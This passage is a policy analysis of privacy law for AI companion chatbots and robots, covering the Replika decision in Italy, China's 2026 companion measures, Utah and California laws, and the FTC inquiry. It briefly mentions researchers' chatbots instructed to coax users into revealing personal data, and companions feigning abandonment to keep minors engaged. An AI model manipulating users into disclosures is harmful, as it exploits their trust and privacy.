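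Advertising is the use of personal data that a companion robot's maker would find hardest to justify legally. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a social network funded by advertising couldn't rely on its contract with users to justify personalised advertisements, or on its own interests if users hadn't consented. The maker of a robot that its owner has already paid for would have an even weaker claim to need such advertisements.

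Separating the uses also lets her refuse one without losing the others. If she objects to training, the robot can still ask how she is sleeping. A maker that bundled all four into one "accept" button would have trouble proving she had agreed to the third or fourth.

Where the remark reveals something about her health, the maker needs an exception under Article 9 as well as a legal basis under Article 6. Luka told the Garante that users share sensitive facts with Replika spontaneously, and that their explicit consent therefore covers the processing. If that were right, confiding in the machine would itself count as consent, and the stricter rules would never restrain a machine people like talking to. But explicit consent has to be a statement about the use of the data, which "I can't sleep" is not. The Garante cited Article 9 when it blocked the app but left it out of the formal charges, so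 the decision doesn't settle whether Luka's argument holds.

### The question of training

Luka said it collected users' reactions to individual replies, such as "love" or "offensive", their ratings of whole conversations, and snippets of the surrounding chat. It said it then removed names, addresses and other identifiers, shuffled the snippets and used the result to refine the model. On this basis, it told the authority that it didn't use personal data to develop the model.

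That is doubtful, because producing an anonymous snippet means first processing a personal conversation, and this step needs its own legal basis. Luka seems to have accepted this, since it claimed a legitimate interest. Removing names also doesn't always make text anonymous. GPT-4 inferred personal facts from Reddit comments that had been through an anonymising tool. A short, shuffled snippet reveals much less than a whole comment history, so Luka's method would have protected many users. But the snippets came from moments that users had reacted to, which were probably more emotional than average.

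A company that relies on legitimate interest has to pass a three-step test, and the authority found no sign that Luka had worked through it. First, the company must have a lawful interest, and wanting a better chatbot easily qualifies. Second, it must need this data, which means it couldn't manage with volunteers' conversations or invented ones. Third, it must weigh its interest against the user's, taking into account what the user would reasonably expect. People who tell a companion about a bereavement probably don't expect to be helping with product development, though a clear notice and an easy way to opt out would strengthen the company's case.

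The authority didn't decide whether Luka could have passed. It announced a separate investigation into the legal basis for Replika's AI system from development to use, particularly for training. Robot makers therefore know from the 2025 decision that they must name a legal basis for training before they start, but not which basis would be good enough.

### Children and an adults-only companion

Before the block, anyone could register for Replika with a name, an email address and a gender. The app took no action even when users made it clear that they were children. The Garante treated this as a failure of data minimisation. Luka offered the service only to adults, so it had no need to collect any child's data, including conversations.

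The authority rejected a separate charge that Luka lacked valid consent to process children's data. It reasoned that because Luka didn't offer Replika to children, the company had no duty to find a legal basis for processing that wasn't supposed to happen.

The age checks Luka added later were easy to get round. The app made rejected users wait 24 hours before trying another birth date, but they could avoid the wait by using private browsing and a different email address. Users could also change their date of birth after registering without any check, so a child who had lied to get in could later enter her real age and keep using the app. During conversations, the app asked users about their age only if they said outright that they were under 18.

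Better age checks can themselves intrude on privacy. Software that looks for signs that a user is a child has to analyse everybody's conversations, including those of adults. Age checks are even harder on a robot, because a grandmother may prove her age when she sets it up and her seven-year-old grandson may talk to it later. The robot could estimate on board, from the voice, whether a child is speaking and then stop storing what it hears, without identifying the child. It would sometimes mistake an adult for a child, but usually the only consequence would be that the adult's conversation wasn't saved.

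### China's rule on training with conversations

The GDPR covers AI companions as a general data protection law, but China has written rules specifically for AI that imitates a human personality and keeps up an emotional relationship with its user. The Cyberspace Administration of China released a draft for public comment in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025). Five government bodies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) gives the full text in Japanese.

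The final rule on training is narrower than the draft. The draft barred companies from training models on any of a user's conversations without separate consent, meaning consent to that use alone rather than to a general agreement. The final Article 16 requires separate consent only for conversations that count as sensitive personal information. Under China's privacy law, that category includes health, religion, finances, biometric data, everything about children under 14, and other information whose leak could easily harm someone's dignity or safety. Remarks about sleeplessness probably qualify as health information. A year of remarks about a difficult brother might not count as sensitive, although a lawyer could argue that exposing them would damage the speaker's dignity.

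A company that follows the narrower rule literally must separate sensitive remarks from ordinary ones, which is hard to do reliably in conversation. A cautious company may find it simpler to ask for consent for everything. The Chinese law firm Han Kun advises in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026) that the industry may have to change its usual practice of training on conversations unless users opt out.

Companies still may not give conversations to third parties unless the user explicitly agrees or a law provides for it. As in the draft, users must be able to delete their chat history, and the final version adds a right to copy it. If a service closes, a copy may be all that a user can keep. The draft would also have let guardians demand the deletion of a child's past conversations. The final text omits that clause, but companies still need a guardian's consent to process the data of a child under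 14.

The most unusual provision, in Article 8, forbids companion services to generate content that induces people to reveal private or personal information, or tricks them into it. The draft covered only confidential and sensitive information. The sympathetic chatbots that Zhan and colleagues instructed to collect personal data would very probably break the final rule. It is harder to say whether a robot that asks how its owner slept would break it, since almost any friendly question invites a personal answer. Regulators will presumably have to consider why the company had the robot ask.

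The measures also lead companies to collect more personal data. Providers must obtain a user's age and details such as an emergency contact, detect users in extreme distress and notice signs of excessive dependence. To do this, they have to monitor how people feel and how much they use the service. They must also protect privacy while doing so, but the measures don't specify how to reconcile the two requirements. The company's records also come to include another bystander, the emergency contact, who is usually a relative.

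The fines under the measures themselves are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives the maximum as 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for violations that harm someone's life or health. But regulators can also order a service to stop, and China's general privacy law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover.

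### Utah's limits on selling and advertising

Utah passed a law on mental health chatbots in 2025 that deals more directly with the sale of data. Utah Code's *Protection of personal information* (2026) forbids a supplier to sell or share a user's identifiable health information, or anything the user types or says to the chatbot. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the exceptions cover sharing that the chatbot needs to work, and sharing with health providers if the user consents. A supplier could therefore still send a user's messages to a language-model company to generate replies, but could not sell them to a data broker, even if the user had clicked "accept".

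The law might also matter in a bankruptcy, because an outright ban on selling what users said gives a state a definite ground for objecting to a sale. A court would have to decide whether the ban would block the sale of an entire company, including its users' chats.

The chatbot may promote a product during a conversation only if it clearly labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025), the supplier also may not use what the user says to decide whether to show her an advertisement, to choose the product or to tailor the pitch. A robot that recommended a supplement because its owner said she was grieving would break this rule, and nobody would have to prove that the recommendation changed her mind or harmed her. The supplier may still use what she says to decide whether to advertise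 the chatbot itself, so telling it she is lonely could prompt an offer of a premium subscription.

These protections apply only to mental health chatbots. According to the National Law Review's summary, a product meets the definition if its supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help someone manage a mental health condition. A company can therefore avoid the law by selling its product as "a friend for your desk" rather than "a therapist in your pocket", even if users confide the same things to it.

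### California and the states that followed

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is better known than Utah's law, but it concentrates on safety and gives users almost no control over their data. Operators of companion chatbots must disclose that the companion is artificial when someone might reasonably think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027 they must report each year on how often they referred users to crisis services, and these reports may not contain personal information. The law doesn't otherwise limit what a company may do with the conversations.

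Laws passed since then have mostly followed California's example. New statutes in Oregon and Washington, both effective from January 2027, address suicide, self-harm, sexual exploitation and, for minors, tactics such as pretending to feel abandoned, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026). By June 2026 at least seven states had restricted how chatbots deal with minors, according to MLex (2026). Americans therefore have more protection against harmful replies from a companion than against its maker's use of what they confide.

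### Which robots these laws cover

None of the three laws was written mainly for robots, but their definitions depend on how a system behaves, and a system in a robot can behave the same way. The table applies the laws to four machines.

| Machine | China's measures | Utah's law | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper, answering with stock phrases | Doubtful | No, because it exempts purely scripted output | Probably not, because its replies don't adapt |
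| A tabletop companion built on a language model | Very likely | Only if people would expect help with a mental health condition | Very likely |
| A wellbeing coach in an employer's meeting room | Probably not, if the employer runs it for its own staff | Probably | Uncertain |
| A smart speaker used for timers and music | No | No | No, because it exempts speakers that don't sustain a relationship |

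California's exemption for smart speakers is the clearest evidence that a robot can fall within SB 243. The legislature evidently thought that physical devices might count, and excluded only voice assistants that neither maintain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. Companies that market robots as empathetic are advertising both of these features, which would disqualify the robots from the exemption.

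In China, the law firm Han Kun cites children's companion toys as a typical example of a physical machine with emotional interaction, and warns that one product can fall under several sets of rules. A care robot with a lifelike face might have to satisfy the companion measures, draft rules on digital humans, and robot safety standards. The firm also points out that Chinese privacy law has no practical guidance for a device that is always present and always sensing. The companion measures don't fill that gap because they cover conversations, but not what a device senses in the surrounding room.

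The measures protect the public in mainland China, but not an American child whose robot stores its conversations on a Chinese server. Latham & Watkins thinks the measures are unlikely to apply to companies based abroad.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The United States has no federal law on AI companions, but in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots work as companions. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. No robot maker is among them. The orders are part of a study and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

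The FTC's questions about data are at least as useful as those about children's safety, which got most of the publicity. According to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*, the companies must account for what users type, what the chatbot answers, and what software summarizes or infers from the exchange. They must also explain how long they keep this data and how users can delete it. Outsiders can test what a chatbot says, but it usually takes a regulator with the power to demand answers to find out what a company has concluded about its users.

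The commission had still not released its findings in June 2026. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that month that he had picked only a few companies because "we didn't want this thing to last forever", MLex reported. Nearly a year after the orders, Just Security noted that the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

### A voluntary standard for emulated empathy

IEEE 7014-2024, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, gives engineers guidance on the ethics of "emulated empathy". It covers systems that identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions and other mental states. Under the standard, developers should address the ethical questions these systems raise during design, development and use. Its scope suits empathetic robots better than most of the law does. It covers a robot that labels its owner "sad", whether or not the label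 counts as health data, and whether the software inferred it from her face or her words.

The standard is voluntary, and a user can't sue a company for breaching it. A hospital or state agency that pays for hundreds of companion robots could give it some force by writing it into the contract and asking to see the developer's records before renewing. Someone buying a single robot online couldn't negotiate these terms.

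### Asking permission or forbidding the use

China lets a company train models on sensitive conversations if the user separately agrees, but Utah forbids a supplier from using what a user said to choose advertisements, even if the user agrees.

The best argument for consent is that people want different things. A man whose speech has changed after a stroke may be glad to donate recordings if they help the next model understand people like him. Another user may find the idea unbearable. A ban would treat them alike, and the legislature, rather than the man, would decide how his words are used. Consent also works better for uses nobody has thought of yet, since a company can describe a new use and ask for permission.

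One argument for bans is that when someone is lonely or attached to a companion, her agreement is weak evidence that she accepts a use that works against her. Another is that consent doesn't protect bystanders, because nobody asks them. Compliance with a ban is also much easier to check. An auditor can find out whether software uses conversations to select advertisements, but nobody can find out whether a million users understood a consent screen.

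Bans can hurt the people they are meant to protect, as happened in China this summer. Around the time the country's measures took effect, the companies behind its largest AI assistants, including Doubao and Qwen, shut down the custom characters that millions of users had built, with about ten days' notice for Doubao and Qwen users. Some parents were relieved, but Just Security describes people mourning characters they had modelled on dead relatives and trained over years, and others losing a companion they had talked to daily and regarded as a lover.

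The final measures didn't require companies to close these characters to adults. The draft would have forbidden services that imitate an older user's relatives, but the government dropped that clause and added a ban on virtual relatives and partners for minors only. The companies apparently closed the characters to avoid violating a ban on inducing emotional dependence, because the measures don't make clear where comfort ends and dependence begins. Smaller apps kept running, so some users may have moved to companies with fewer resources to protect their data.

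Not every ban has this effect. A rule against using conversations to choose advertisements is precise enough that a company can obey it and leave every character running. Its main drawback is financial, because advertising pays for free services, and without it some people who can't afford $40 a month might have no companion at all. But the company could still show them advertisements that aren't based on their conversations, which would earn less per user but probably still bring in some money. A bereaved user might also have welcomed a suggestion of a grief counsellor, but she can still ask for one, and Utah's law lets a chatbot recommend a therapist.

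Asking permission therefore seems right for uses that a fair number of people would want once they understood them, such as memory, training and sending updates to a daughter, provided that those who refuse lose nothing else. Selling conversations and using what people confided to target advertisements are different, because they benefit almost no one but the company and it is hard to imagine many users asking for them. Forbidding those two uses would take little away from anyone who values a companion.

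Such a ban would work better if it depended on how people use a product rather than how the company labels it. Utah's protection no longer applies when a company stops mentioning mental health, and China's measures exempt work assistants and study aids that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. Just Security points out that a writing assistant can become a confidant. A user might tell it about her sister while drafting the eulogy, and she would have the same reason as a companion app's user to object if an advertiser profited from what she said.
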